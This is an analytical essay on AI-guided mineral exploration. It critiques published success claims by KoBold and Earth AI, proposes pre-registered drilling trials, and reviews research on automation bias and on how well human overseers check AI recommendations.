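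Niederau (2025), writing about geothermal exploration, contrasts a hole's efficacy with the value of its information, which is measured in money. A hole can have high efficacy and no monetary value. Suppose that developing the prospect would gain $40 million if the fault hypothesis is right and lose $60 million if it is wrong. At even odds, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company should not develop it. If a hole hits ore, the probability that the hypothesis is right rises to 90%, and the expected gain is $30 million (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60). Since the hole has a 50% chance of hitting ore, it is worth $15 million before subtracting the cost of drilling.

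If the possible loss were $400 million, the company would expect to lose $4 million even after a hit, so it should abandon the project whatever the result. The hole would then be worth nothing, although its efficacy would still be 0.53 bits. Niederau considers efficacy particularly useful when a project's economics are uncertain. A company that knows its costs and prices reasonably well should also calculate the hole's value in money.

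### Planning a whole campaign

The best first hole may depend on what the company could do after each possible result. Planning every hole in advance is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten drill sites from 100. Mern and Caers (2023), in *The Intelligent Prospector v1.0*, instead treat exploration as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when the true situation is hidden. It has four main parts:

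- The belief is a probability distribution over what may be underground. In practice, it is often a large set of simulated deposits.
- An action is a measurement at a chosen location, or a final decision to mine or abandon the prospect.
- An observation is the result of a measurement.
- The reward is the profit or loss from mining, minus the cost of the measurements. Abandoning the prospect earns nothing.

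After each observation, the program updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief(*s*) ∝ P(observation | *s*, action) × old belief(*s*)

where *s* is one possible version of the subsurface. Versions that predicted the result well gain probability, and the rest lose it. Before each action, the program simulates 10,000 possible continuations of the campaign and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward.

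The program has to look ahead because every measurement costs money up front, and at the start the prospect looks unprofitable on average. Mern and Caers note that a program that considered only the next step would therefore abandon every prospect immediately.

They tested the method on simulated maps, with 100 deposits for each of three settings. The program could take up to 25 measurements. It estimated the size of a deposit about as well after 7 to 10 measurements as a fixed grid did after 16. It also adjusted its effort to the difficulty of the decision. In one set of examples, it took 4 measurements on a clearly unprofitable deposit, 10 on a clearly profitable one and 22 on one near the break-even point. In the version of the test where each measurement had to be close to the last, its final decisions were:

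| Setting | Profitable deposits it chose to mine | Unprofitable deposits it abandoned | Average measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ore body, known centre | 28 of 32 | 66 of 68 | 6.5 |
| One ore body, unknown position | 18 of 19 | 78 of 81 | 6.5 |
| Two ore bodies, unknown positions | 13 of 19 | 80 of 81 | 6.2 |

With two ore bodies, the program made the correct decision 93% of the time but abandoned 6 of the 19 profitable deposits (about 32%). Abandoning every deposit would have been correct 81% of the time. The program also took slightly fewer measurements here than in the easier settings, which suggests it was overconfident.

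Mern and Caers attribute the failures to the program's belief, meaning its set of simulated deposits, rather than to its planning. The set had lost too many of the deposits with two ore bodies, so the program often settled on a single body before it had found the other. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (Corso, Bigeard and Kochenderfer, 2025) explains this problem, called particle depletion. If a program starts with 1,000 simulated deposits and each hole is consistent with a fifth of those that remain, only one or two are left after four holes. The program then looks almost certain only because it has run out of alternatives.

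Corso and colleagues instead trained neural networks to generate new deposits that fit all the holes drilled so far. On a similar simulated drilling problem, this gave more accurate beliefs, and one type of network also led to significantly better plans. But the networks learned from simulated deposits, so they are unlikely to generate a kind of geology that was not in the simulation.

The comparison with grid drilling favours the planner in some ways. The grid always covered the centre of the map, even when the ore could be elsewhere. More importantly, the planner's starting probabilities came from the same rules that generated the deposits, which a real company would not know.

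### When every starting hypothesis is wrong

In *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the planner four geological hypotheses. They used an invented copper deposit because they could not disclose data from Mingomba, where a version of the method had helped plan drilling. In their model, the copper-bearing layer is thicker inside a graben (a block of ground that has dropped between faults), and its grade is higher where copper-rich fluids have altered the rock. The hypotheses differed in whether there were one or two grabens and one or two altered zones.

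In 17 simulated deposits, each with two grabens and two altered zones, the planner matched the decision accuracy of a 36-hole grid with fewer than half as many holes. In one example, it needed only nine. At $1 million a hole, halving the number would save $18 million if real ground behaved like the simulation. But the planner could stop once it had enough information and the grid could not, so some of the saving may come from stopping sooner rather than from choosing better sites. A fairer test would let the grid driller stop early too. Companies considering the method have another reason to want such a test, because several of the researchers worked for KoBold or Terra AI.

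The researchers then removed the correct hypothesis from the planner's belief. In one example, the belief no longer allowed for a second altered zone, and after eight holes the planner rejected a highly profitable deposit as uneconomic. This is the same kind of failure as the ensemble's in the barren granite, because every version of the subsurface in the planner's belief shared the mistake. Mern and colleagues expect such cases to be normal, since geologists' early hypotheses are usually wrong.

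It is hard to recognise that all the hypotheses are wrong, because even the correct one gives any exact series of results a tiny probability. If it gives each hole's result a probability of 10%, it gives a series of ten results a probability of one in 10 billion. Bayes' rule does not help, because it only divides belief among the hypotheses on the list. If all of them are bad, the least bad one can end up with a probability close to 100%.

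Mern and colleagues solve this by adding a null hypothesis that is certainly false. It has a realistic range of grades and thicknesses but scatters them at random. If this random noise explains the holes better than every geological hypothesis does, the geological hypotheses are probably all wrong. Suppose noise gives each hole's result a probability of 5%. After ten holes, a correct hypothesis that gives each result 10% is about 1,000 times as likely as noise. Noise is about 9,500 times as likely as a wrong hypothesis that gives each result 2%, so the geologists should reject that hypothesis.

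In an example that included the correct hypothesis, this check eliminated two wrong hypotheses after two holes and the third after seven, and kept the correct one. When all the hypotheses were wrong, the planner's holes revealed this sooner on average than grid drilling, which could not rule them all out at the spacing used. The planner did this even though it was optimizing for profit rather than for testing hypotheses.

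The check has limits. Random noise explains any real geology poorly, so a hypothesis that is only partly right can fit the data better than noise for a long time. The simulation also assumed that each hole shows directly whether it is inside a graben or an altered zone, which real drill core may not. And the check helps only if it flags a problem before the planner abandons the deposit. In the failed example, the planner abandoned the deposit after eight holes, when the check was not yet switched on, so it is unclear whether it would have flagged the problem in time.

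Mern and colleagues leave it to people to propose new hypotheses when the check rejects the old ones. Caers wants geologists to state in advance which results would prove each hypothesis wrong, so that they cannot explain away a bad result later. Many companies will find it hard to afford drilling that tests their hypotheses. Small exploration firms usually depend on investors who provide more money when a hole hits ore. This gives the firms a reason to drill where all their hypotheses predict ore, even though a hole there is least likely to show that the hypotheses are wrong.

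## The record of AI-guided mineral exploration

Some investors have funded years of AI-guided drilling. To judge a model by the results, an outsider has to know what the model contributed, what the drilling confirmed and how a team using conventional methods would have done on the same ground. Companies rarely publish all of this, and most accounts come from people who sell the method, helped develop it or own part of the project.

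### Mingomba

The owners of Mingomba knew they had a very large copper deposit before KoBold had drilled much of it. Companies had been drilling nearby since the 1950s, and KoBold announced its $150 million investment only in December 2022. When Goldman spoke to Mining For Zambia in 2023, KoBold had two rigs at work and three more on the way. There was already an estimate of 247 million tonnes of ore at an average of 3.6% copper, or about 8.9 million tonnes of copper. Press reports often credit AI with finding the deposit. The South African newspaper Business Day, for example, wrote that KoBold discovered it, at a historically overlooked site, by analysing a century of prospecting data.

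Caers gives a more careful account in *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*. Despite the title, he writes that KoBold "characterized" the deposit, which means working out the size, shape and grade of something already located. He does credit AI with helping to identify the high-grade part. Unsupervised learning on data from the old holes identified a promising zone, and the planning program then determined where to drill. It used tens of thousands of three-dimensional models that the team built from specialists' competing hypotheses about the deposit. After about eight months of drilling, Caers writes, the team had confidently appraised the high-grade part.

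The drilling confirmed that rich ore was there. It did not show that the program needed fewer holes than a conventional team would have, because nobody drilled the same ground using another method. In *AI in Mineral Exploration*, a 2026 conference paper, Caers describes the planning at Mingomba as substantially more efficient than drilling on a grid. He cites his 2023 study with Mern for this claim, but that study used simulated deposits. His research group helped develop the program, so he is well informed about it but not an independent source.

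According to Business Day, KoBold claims to have drilled more than 120,000 metres at Mingomba in under three years, which would be enough for about 70 holes 1,700 metres deep. Without a conventional drilling plan for the same deposit to compare it with, an outsider cannot tell whether that is a lot of drilling or a little.

KoBold broke ground on a $2.3 billion mine in 2026, before completing its engineering studies. The mine is expected to produce more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, according to Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg News. Mfikeyi Makayi, the head of KoBold's Africa unit, said the company had to move quickly because similar projects usually take more than 15 years to reach production. The ore lies about 1,700 metres down in very wet ground. KoBold has never brought a mine into production and expects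 a final cost estimate only in 2027.

The groundbreaking is evidence that KoBold and its backers believe in the deposit, but it does not test the model further. The model may have been right about the copper even if the mine fails because pumping costs too much. If the mine succeeds, drilling a grid of holes might have led to the same mine. Mining will show whether the grade and thickness are what KoBold predicted. Outsiders could use that result to judge the model if KoBold published its predictions before reaching the ore, but its Mingomba data were still confidential when Mern and colleagues wrote in 2024.

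Mingomba also provides little evidence about KoBold's main ambition, which is to raise the rate of discovery twentyfold. KoBold's *AI Hunts* defines successful exploration as the number of big deposits discovered per dollar invested. Mingomba should not count towards that number, because others had drilled the deposit before KoBold bought into it.

### Fontenoy

Earth AI, a San Francisco company that explores in Australia, has a better claim to have searched where others had not. It uses its own model and drill rigs. Earth AI says the model marks zones of about two square kilometres, which geologists then visit to decide what to drill. Its best-documented project is Fontenoy in New South Wales, which it explores with the listed company Legacy Minerals.

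Fontenoy made the news in February 2024, in reports such as Canadian Mining Journal's *Legacy uses AI to discover platinum in Australia* (2024). Legacy Minerals' stock exchange announcement, *Artificial Intelligence makes New Magmatic PGE-Ni-Cu Discovery* (2024), has an equally confident title but gives much more detail. Earth AI had drilled three holes. It drilled one into a body of dunite, a rock that can host nickel and copper sulphides, but found no such sulphides there. It drilled another to find a buried sheet of igneous rock that turned out not to exist. The last hole hit 34 metres of rock averaging 0.46 grams per tonne of palladium, platinum and gold combined, starting 386 metres down the hole.

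The best 10 metres of that interval averaged 1.18 grams per tonne and held about three-quarters of the metal. The other 24 metres averaged only about 0.16. Legacy Minerals stated that it had applied no cut-off grade, a minimum below which rock does not count towards the interval. Without one, an explorer can report a wider interval by including lower-grade rock. Legacy Minerals later announced 120 metres at 0.30 grams per tonne, and The Market Online's *Legacy ‘unpacks’ palladium, platinum mineralisation at Fontenoy* (2024) reported 360 metres at 0.12, again with no cut-off. These results show that the metals are widespread, but not that anyone could mine them at a profit.

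The discovery is still geologically interesting because Legacy Minerals knew of no earlier find of this type in the region. Earlier explorers at Fontenoy had looked for shallow nickel and had not tested for platinum-group metals. The model's contribution is less clear. It produced a range of targets, but the idea of looking for this kind of deposit came from checking them on the ground. Surface rock samples near the successful hole contained up to 0.45% nickel, which might have persuaded a geologist to drill there without a model.

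The failures are also less certain than they look, because Earth AI sent only about 17% of the core for analysis, choosing the parts with visible sulphides, and did not survey the paths of the holes. These choices keep drilling cheap and fast, but a developer who used the results to train the next model would have to guess what was in the other 83% of the core.

By November 2026, Earth AI had drilled 35 holes at Fontenoy, totalling 20,919 metres. Nobody had yet reported a formal estimate of tonnage and grade there, known as a mineral resource under Australia's JORC reporting code. Business Day described the find as one of the largest palladium deposits in Australia, but nobody can rank a deposit by size without estimating how much metal it holds.

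About two-thirds of the drilling was at Meridian, a copper-gold zone beside the palladium. According to finanzen.at's *AI strikes copper-gold where explorers gave up in 1969* (2026), Earth AI's newest model flagged Meridian in January 2026, drilling began five weeks later, and the first hole hit mineralisation. However, Legacy Minerals had already described an 8-kilometre zone of copper and gold at Fontenoy in its 2024 announcement, and past drilling had found both metals along the whole length. One old hole had intersected 79 metres at 0.27% copper, starting almost at the surface. A new hole in that zone was therefore likely to hit some copper whatever the model predicted. In July 2025, after an airborne survey, the company was also preparing to test copper-gold targets across the project (Legacy Minerals, 2025).

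Earth AI claims that Meridian is one large, continuous system. The explorers who drilled there in 1969 and 1997 thought the copper occurred in small, scattered patches. Earth AI has traced the copper for about 3 kilometres and to a depth of more than 478 metres, which supports the new interpretation. A resource estimate will be a stricter test, because it requires enough holes to show that the grade persists between them.

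Earth AI and Legacy Minerals both gain from good news about Fontenoy. Under the original agreement, Earth AI would earn a royalty of up to 3% if a hole met an agreed standard. A later deal, reported by Stockhead, lets it earn up to 80% of the project by spending A$4.5 million on exploration. These interests are a reason to read the drilling tables before the headlines, but they don't make the assays false, and Legacy Minerals disclosed the two failed holes.

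### A 75% success rate

Earth AI also claims to be far more successful than its competitors. *Earth AI raises US$20 million for AI driven mineral exploration* (Watts, 2025) gives its discovery success rate as 75%, against an estimated industry average of 0.5%. If both figures measured the same thing, Earth AI would be 150 times as successful as the average explorer.

Earth AI's 75% success rate comes from only four attempts. Not Boring's *Earth AI*, an essay by an investor in the company, reports that Earth AI made discoveries in three of its first four attempts and paused the other because of drilling problems and the pandemic. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 99%.

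An attempt here is a project, which may involve many drill holes. Fontenoy counts as one success in one attempt, although two of its first three holes failed. Earth AI has used other measures in the slides of *Exploration Targeting in the Tasmanides* (2022), in a 2023 press release, and in *Turbocharging exploration to build the electric future* on its website.

| Stated rate | What counts as a success | Out of what |
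|---|---|---|
| 26% (slides, 2022) | Successful "targeting" in unexplored land | Not defined |
| 1 in 8 (press release, 2023) | The discovery of a molybdenum deposit | Holes drilled |
| 66% (website) | A discovery | Not defined |
| 75% (2025) | A discovery | Projects attempted |
| 0.5% (industry average) | A mineable deposit, according to Business Day | Exploration attempts |

The meaning of "discovery" also varies. The website defines it as finding a deposit at least as good as known mines. In the 2022 slides, a project passes the drilling stage when a hole meets criteria that "suggest a potentially economic mineral deposit". One good hole can meet this standard years before the company knows whether the deposit could support a mine. Fontenoy appears to have met it, but would not yet count under the standard Business Day uses for the industry figure, which is a mineable deposit.

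By Not Boring's own figures, explorers drilled 53,582 holes on 15,515 projects in 2023 and made about 45 new discoveries, a rate of 0.29% per project and 0.08% per hole. The industry average of 0.5% is therefore plausible as a rough rate per project. But many of the other 15,470 projects probably also had a promising hole, and would have counted as successes by the standard in the slides. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would apply the same definition of success to both groups.

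The mismatch leads to unrealistic forecasts. Not Boring estimates that Earth AI could bring a deposit to the point of construction with about 1.55 years and $3.1 million of drilling. These numbers follow if 21.6% of Earth AI's discoveries go on to become mines, the share that the company's website gives for 208 Australian projects. The expected number of attempts for each mine is then

1 / (0.75 × 0.216) ≈ 6.2,

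at three months and $500,000 an attempt. The calculation assumes that one of Earth AI's early drilling successes is as likely to become a mine as a discovery in that Australian count. At Fontenoy, Earth AI was still working towards a first resource estimate nearly three years after its first success. At the $100 a metre that Watts reports as the company's cost, the drilling there would have come to about $2.1 million.

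Earth AI's headline success rate has also stayed at 75% as its record has grown. New Atlas' *Startup harnesses the power of AI in the ongoing hunt for minerals* repeated the figure in May 2026, when the company had 7,000 metres of drilling samples awaiting laboratory results. By November it had 25 active projects. An up-to-date success rate would require the result of every project it has drilled. Earth AI may well be better than the average explorer, but the published rates cannot show by how much.

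### A saving of more than half

A model can also reduce the drilling needed to measure a known deposit. Mern reports that AI-guided drilling matched the results of a conventional campaign with about 45% of the metres drilled. At the $1 million a hole cited earlier, a company that had planned 40 equally deep holes would save about $22 million.

The case study began with data from a real conventional drilling campaign on a faulted copper deposit. The program built about 1,000 possible versions of the deposit and chose drill holes in batches of four, as if for four rigs. It stopped when its estimate of the copper was statistically comparable to the full campaign's. The two estimates of the volume of low-grade ore differed by about 6%.

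The numbers in the paper come from a synthetic deposit that Terra AI built to resemble the real one and keep the same relative results. This is an understandable way to protect a client's data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the 45% against real drill core. Mern works for Terra AI, which sells this kind of planning. Sacra's *Terra AI Productized Expert Intelligence* reports that the company names BHP and Rio Tinto among its customers.

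As in the simulated comparison with grid drilling, only the program could stop early. If the conventional holes had already given a comparable estimate after 60% of their metres, the program would have needed three-quarters as much drilling as the conventional team (45/60), saving 25% instead of 55%. Matching the conventional estimate also doesn't show that either is right.

Mern found that, before any new drilling, the program's range of likely copper content was about three times narrower than the range experts gave. A narrower range is an improvement only if it is calibrated. This range runs from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so it should contain the true amount in 40% of deposits, which cannot be tested with only one deposit.

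Other developers claim larger reductions in drilling. In *Drilling down*, from Stanford's TomKat Center, the software company ExploreTech cites one client study in which its method did as well as standard drilling with 85% fewer holes. Caers has suggested a fivefold reduction, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *AI could cut mineral exploration drilling by fivefold, says Stanford’s Jef Caers*. By these claims, AI-guided exploration needs between roughly half and about a seventh of the usual drilling, but all the claims come from people who develop such systems. Some reduction is plausible, because drilling on a fixed grid makes no use of what earlier holes have revealed. A company should not budget for any of these reductions until it has seen one tested in the field.

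### Targets nobody has drilled

The Kogodai study, from September 2026, uses real data. Its neural network identified additional targets, which Veshchezerova and colleagues recommend verifying, but they do not report that anyone has drilled them. Geologists who reviewed the new areas thought them promising, which is encouraging, but drilling is meant to check such judgments.

The network separated ore-bearing blocks from barren ones with an AUC of 0.93. At a cutoff of 0.08% copper, it flagged about 75% of the ore-bearing blocks and 9% of the barren ones. But the researchers calculated these figures on blocks sampled by drill holes and trenches, and they describe no test on holes held back from training. The figures therefore mainly show how well the network reproduces its training data.

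They are also confident because the network recovered all four known mineralised zones covered by its survey data without being given their boundaries. However, it had learned from copper assays taken inside those zones. A simple map of the assays would probably show the zones too, so the real test of the model is its new targets.

The labels on the barren blocks are also doubtful. Laboratories had analysed only 26.3% of the core, mostly where geologists could see sulphides, and the researchers assigned the rest a copper value at the laboratory detection limit. Any rock that contains copper but no visible sulphides therefore counts as barren in both the training and the test.

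In the study, the network supported some targets that geophysicists had proposed from the electrical surveys and downgraded others. The company could test whether the network added anything to the surveys by drilling a few targets from each group. Drilling only the supported targets would not show this.

### Failures that stay out of the record

Few public accounts describe an AI-chosen target that failed. The two barren hypotheses at Fontenoy are known because a listed company reported them alongside a success. An investor's essay describes the project that Earth AI paused as one the company still expects to prove. No one appears to have published an independent audit of an AI exploration company's full list of targets.

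Companies have ordinary reasons to stay silent. A client may own the results, and a small explorer that announces a barren hole may lose its funding. ExploreTech says in *ExploreTech's drill targeting software proves itself at Giant Mining's metals project* (Dunne) that it had not previously been able to share any real-world drilling results. The first result it shared was a success, in which drilling confirmed its software's prediction of the depth of copper at a site in Nevada. But readers cannot tell how many predictions for other clients were wrong.

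Selective reporting can make useless methods look good. Suppose 30 companies each drill ten holes on ground where 2% of holes succeed, using models that are no better than chance. Each company has an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^10), so five or six of them will probably have a discovery to announce. If the rest don't report their results, the public record will contain only successes. Even if every announcement is accurate, readers couldn't tell from that record whether the models work.

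A few well-publicised failures would also be weak evidence against a model, because most drill holes will be barren even with a good one. Only a complete list of results can show whether a model works.

### A fair trial

One or more companies could produce such a list by running a trial. Before drilling, the model's developers would register each target with an outside body, giving its location, depth and predicted chance of success. They would also have to define success, for example as a minimum width and grade above a stated cut-off, and fix the number of holes allowed for each target. The number matters because the Fontenoy project would have failed a trial that allowed one hole and might have passed one that allowed three. Developers who worry about competitors could register their targets under seal and publish them after drilling.

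A conventional team would choose targets on the same ground as the AI-guided team, with the same data and budget but without the model. To make the comparison fair, the conventional team should include geologists who work with several hypotheses. The rigs would drill both teams' targets in random order, and a laboratory would analyse all the core without knowing which team had chosen each hole. If both teams chose the same site, one set of holes would count for both.

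The most informative sites are those where the model and the geologists disagree. At a copper mine in Chile, a model predicted high grades beyond a fault that the site's geologists regarded as the edge of the ore. Drilling found high-grade copper there, and the geologists changed their interpretation of the fault. One such case doesn't establish a success rate, but a company learns more about the model from it than from another hit inside a known zone.

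The trial's designers also have to specify whether they are testing the model alone or together with its users. Earth AI's latest model has identified about 4,500 potential targets in Australia, and the company is working on 25 projects. If its geologists choose which targets to drill, the result measures how well the whole company performs. To test the model alone, someone would have to draw targets at random from its list. A buyer of the software needs to know how well the model performs alone, while an investor in Earth AI may care more about the company's overall performance.

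The organisers would then publish the result for every registered target, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a team could improve its success rate by pausing projects that were going badly. The organisers should list any target that was never drilled as having no result, so that readers can calculate the rate with and without it.

The size of the trial depends on the difference it has to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two teams' true success rates, the number of targets that each team needs is roughly

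*n* = 7.84 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each team needs about 59 targets if success means a promising intersection and the success rates are 30% with the model and 10% without it. In 2022, Earth AI quoted a minimum of $110,000 per hole. At that price, with three holes per target, the trial would cost about $39 million. If success instead means a deposit worth mining, and the rates are 3% and 1%, each team needs about 764 targets, and the trial would cost about $500 million on the same assumptions about drilling.

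If Earth AI's 75% and the industry's 0.5% did measure the same thing, a much smaller trial would be enough. With ten targets each, the AI team would probably succeed at seven or eight, and the conventional team would have a 95% chance of finding nothing. The trial would require 60 holes and cost about $6.6 million, a third of what Earth AI raised in 2025.

Few small explorers could pay for the larger trials. Caers proposes investment funds that spread risk by holding many prospects. Such a fund would be well placed to run a trial, since it would be drilling dozens of targets anyway and would profit from knowing which method to use next. He also wants the JORC code to require companies to quantify their uncertainty. If companies had to publish a probability for each target before drilling, outsiders could check their calibration without a special trial.

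A drilling planner like the one at Mingomba must be tested by a different measure, because the deposit is already known. The organisers could divide a large deposit into blocks and randomly assign half of them to the planner and half to a conventional team, with the same number of holes per block. Each side would predict the tonnage and grade of its blocks. Closely spaced drilling before mining would show whose predictions were more accurate, and the company would have to pay for most of that drilling even without the test.

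## What human oversight adds

A company that cannot afford such a trial may rely instead on a person to check each of the model's recommendations. In *AI could unlock discoveries if geologists stay in control*, Bulbulia (2026) reported that speakers at the Geological Society of South Africa's "AI in Geology" conference in June 2026 described applications with varying degrees of success and warned geologists about their ethical, safety and environmental implications. The condition that geologists stay in control is hard to apply, because a geologist who approves every target is formally in control but adds nothing to the model.

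### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions under which a person can reduce the risk from an AI system. The person must be able to change the system's behavior or its effects, know enough about the situation and the possible remedies, be able to choose an action and carry it out, and want to reduce the risk. For example, a worker whose stop button is broken does not meet the first condition, and a worker whose job is too dull for anyone to stay focused does not meet the third.

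In exploration and plant control, these conditions come down to five practical needs.

| Need | Geologist reviewing a drill target | Operator reviewing a control action |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Can visit the site or order a survey, but may have only the maps the model used | Can check other instruments, but many of them also feed the model |
| Time | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes |
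| Competence | Knows the local rocks, but never learns whether a rejected site held ore | Knows the plant, but may never have seen the rare fault that matters |
| Authority | Can advise against a hole, though a manager may decide | Can override the controller if the plant has a safe fallback |
| A reason to disagree | Loses little by approving a target that later proves barren, since most do | Gets blamed for a needless shutdown, but rarely gets credit for an accident that did not happen |

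Even with months to decide, the geologist may have no independent evidence to check the model against. In the earlier example, a model flagged 104 of 1,000 sites, and 4.5 of those 104 held deposits, a success rate of 4.3%. Suppose a geologist visits every flagged site and approves 80% of those with deposits but only 40% of the barren ones. The company then has about 43 sites to drill, of which 3.6 hold deposits, so its success rate nearly doubles to 8.3%. If the geologist only consults the same magnetic map that caused the model's errors, the barren sites may look as good as those with deposits. If the geologist then approves 80% of both, the success rate stays at 4.3% and the company loses a fifth of the deposits.

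A geologist's review can lose its independence before the geologist sees any target. Caers describes how software turns an electromagnetic survey into a picture of the subsurface using loose assumptions about what the geology should look like. A geologist then interprets the picture using the same geological knowledge, which Caers calls circular reasoning. If the geologist approves a model's target because it matches this picture, the company has counted the same idea three times. The geologist could avoid this by writing down an interpretation before seeing the model's score, and then checking the target against evidence the model never had, such as a fresh rock exposure.

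An operator may get both the diagnosis and the remedy from the same source. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a support panel for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Before any alarm sounds, the panel shows the cause of a predicted failure and a procedure for responding to it. An operator who agrees acknowledges the suggestion and follows the procedure. The early warning gives the operator more time, but it arrives before the alarm that might have confirmed or contradicted it.

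Motivation is the easiest need to overlook. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles of work design to the four conditions, on the grounds that people who find the job meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. A company can also remove penalties for disagreeing, for instance by not counting a justified shutdown against the shift that ordered it.

### Following wrong advice

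Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice or overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag. The second error is closely related to complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors with older automation in settings such as aviation, and of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

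Wrong advice from an AI can greatly impair human judgment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists incorrect suggestions, supposedly from an AI, about mammograms. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and that experience reduced the effect without removing it. The same review describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A company that improves its model may therefore make its overseers less attentive. People also discount correct advice.

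The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a geologist can approve a target with one click but must write a page to reject it, the company should expect too many approvals.

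Other results are more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first made their own identification and then saw a recommendation. They switched to a wrong recommendation, which was counted as automation bias, in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have helped, but the task was too different from reading mammograms for the comparison to show this. The experiment also measured only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they failed to notice what a machine had missed.

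Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This is good news for geologists and plant operators, though the radiologists were experts too. The survey also notes that bias may be stronger when people have to make forecasts, as geologists do when they choose drill targets.

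Giving overseers more time is a sensible precaution but not a proven remedy for automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study of this bias, reports that earlier findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes it worse, possibly because the effect depends on the task.

### When a person and a model do better together

An overseer who catches some of a model's errors can still make the final decisions worse by overruling the model when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

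When people outperformed the AI, combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks.

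| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A simple identity explains both rows. The change in accuracy from adding a person to a model is

*s* × (*h* − *m*)

where *s* is the share of cases in which the person overrules the model, *h* is how often the person is right in those cases, and *m* is how often the model would have been right. People who overruled a fifth of the AI's answers on hotel reviews, and were 20 percentage points less accurate than the AI on those, would produce exactly the observed loss of four points. With the birds, overruling the AI gained 17 points.

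There was room for improvement in both tasks. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on hotel reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% on birds. The people classifying birds came close to that limit, but those judging hotel reviews did not, because they could not tell whether they or the AI was right.

A larger analysis found a similar pattern for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual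 figures may contain errors. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, conventional analysis.

Dividing the work may be better than having a person review complete decisions. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and the studies differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or AI alone was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence either way. In exploration, a model could combine the evidence layers while geologists decide which data to trust and which site visit would test a target. Sterz and colleagues describe another division, based on conformal prediction. If the system finds only one plausible answer, it decides. Otherwise,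 a person chooses from the set of plausible answers. For some tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions.

A company therefore has to know how well its geologists and its model each perform alone before it can tell whether a review will help. Few companies know this, because nobody has run the fair trial that would show it.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure where a rare error is very costly. Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 changes a year, one of which would cause $10 million of damage. An operator wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless changes at a cost of $2,000 each, or about $200,000 a year. Together, the controller and operator make about 100 mistakes a year instead of one. But if the operator has a 30% chance of catching the dangerous change, the review prevents $3 million of damage a year on average. Leaving wages aside, the review is worthwhile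 as long as that chance is above 2%.

An operator may not reach 2%, because someone who sees one dangerous proposal among 10,000 has little reason to stay alert. The plant could measure this in a simulator by hiding a few dangerous proposals among routine ones. The dangerous ones should be rare, since operators who expect one in every session will probably check more carefully than they do at work.

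### Losing the ability to disagree

An overseer who is competent when a company installs a model may later become less competent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

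Some skills last better than others when people rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A plant operator who takes over from an automatic controller needs the same kind of mental skill, because diagnosing a fault is usually harder than moving a valve.

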